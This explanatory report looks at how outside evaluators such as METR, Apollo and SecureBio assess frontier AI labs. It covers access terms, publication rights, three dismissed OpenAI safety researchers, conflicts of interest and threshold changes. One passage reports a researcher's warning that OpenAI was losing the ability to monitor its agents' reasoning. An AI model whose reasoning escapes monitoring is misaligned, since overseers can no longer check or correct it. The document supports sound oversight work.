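OpenAI requires safeguards against misbehaviour for some models it classifies as High in cybersecurity, and Apollo's report should still help outsiders judge whether those safeguards would work. A follow-on assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may come closer to checking the classification itself, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how the results of alignment tests influence its decisions to release a model. However, these tests are not the ones OpenAI uses for its capability thresholds.

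Critics mostly complained that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI answered its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That fairly describes a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-like access two months earlier.

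### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month before. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, and they don't have to be on an approved list first.

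METR may publish its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

These rights seem broad enough for METR to review a threshold classification, since a classification is one of Anthropic's practices and METR has already reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research. METR can disagree publicly, but Anthropic can still release the model, and there is no sign that it has to wait for METR's opinion before classifying or releasing one.

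Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the classification that outsiders find hardest to check. For now, Anthropic can therefore block publication in the field where an independent opinion would be most valuable. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

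Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic has no published outside evaluator in that tier, but it was also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and holding early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even generous access is of limited use to outsiders if employees are afraid to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

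Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

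OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation.

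The public can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not described the breach in any detail, and companies often have legal reasons for keeping quiet about dismissals. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but may not know everything its investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less critical employee.

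The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. If a researcher whose job was to talk to METR could lose that job over how he did it, and nobody outside knows what was allowed, his former colleagues have reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors. Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. Their worst fear did not come true, because OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, though its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

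### Who pays and who chooses

The developer usually picks its own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator that depends on one developer for much of its income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also suggest other ways of paying auditors, and a body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

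Some evaluators already set rules for themselves. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results, discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and keeps control of the analysis in its public reports. But according to *SecureBio*, a summary of the organisation's role in testing Claude Mythos Preview, it also helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic used to assess chemical and biological risks. An evaluator may be slow to notice faults in a test it helped write, although it also understands the test better than a newcomer would.

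The commercial ties can be closer than this. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. thezvi remarks that Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand evaluation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The money could train a lot of evaluators, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so falling out with Anthropic would be expensive.

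### Secrets

Companies and evaluators have argued most over publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some trade secrets are also important evidence about risk. The amount of computing power used to train a model, for example, is useful both to a competitor and to someone judging how capable the next model will be.

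Weapons knowledge is harder to review openly, because a reviewer's explanation of exactly why a model's advice on a pathogen was good might help an attacker as much as the model would. But the public doesn't need those details to benefit from the review. A few reviewers could read the answers on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publish only their conclusion and how confident they are. The full report could go to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Government institutes are well placed to do this work because they already employ people who can handle classified information.

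Secrecy is a good reason to restrict what reviewers publish, but a much weaker reason to restrict what they see. METR's terms at Anthropic mostly restrict publication rather than access. OpenAI, however, can withhold material from Apollo itself for security or intellectual property reasons, so Apollo may not always know what it is missing.

### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

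A small team can also look more thorough than it is. Suppose a company's records contain ten serious problems scattered at random, and the assessors have time to read a fifth of the records. They will almost certainly find something:

chance of finding at least one problem = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

But on average they will find only two of the ten. If the records contain a single serious problem, such as one misjudged classification, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Real assessors do better because they can choose where to look and employees can direct them to the right place, which is another reason a list of approved employees matters.

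A small team could make its work manageable by asking a narrower question. Six people might not be able to audit Anthropic, but they could probably check one classification properly if they had the test results, the model and a few weeks. Training more evaluators will take longer, and money alone won't solve the shortage, because AI companies want to hire most of the people who know how to elicit a frontier model's abilities.

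### Auditing against a weak rule

Even a well-staffed audit with full access might prove little if it checked only whether the company complied with a lenient threshold. It could also do harm if the auditor's reputation made that threshold seem more credible.

An auditor could confirm a classification that would have been different under the developer's earlier threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says in its Risk Report that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. An auditor could examine all the evidence and agree, although the same model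 might well have crossed the original threshold. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, since "significantly" is vague, but an auditor limited to the current text would have no reason to ask about it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so.

Brundage and colleagues would avoid the problem by letting auditors define their own measures and judge a company against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own policy. This is hard for auditors while nobody agrees on what best practice is. A more modest audit against the company's own rules would still establish whether the tests were competent and whether the company reported them honestly, which outsiders mostly can't find out today. When a company has recently changed a threshold,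 the auditor could also apply the old and new wording to the same evidence and publish both results.
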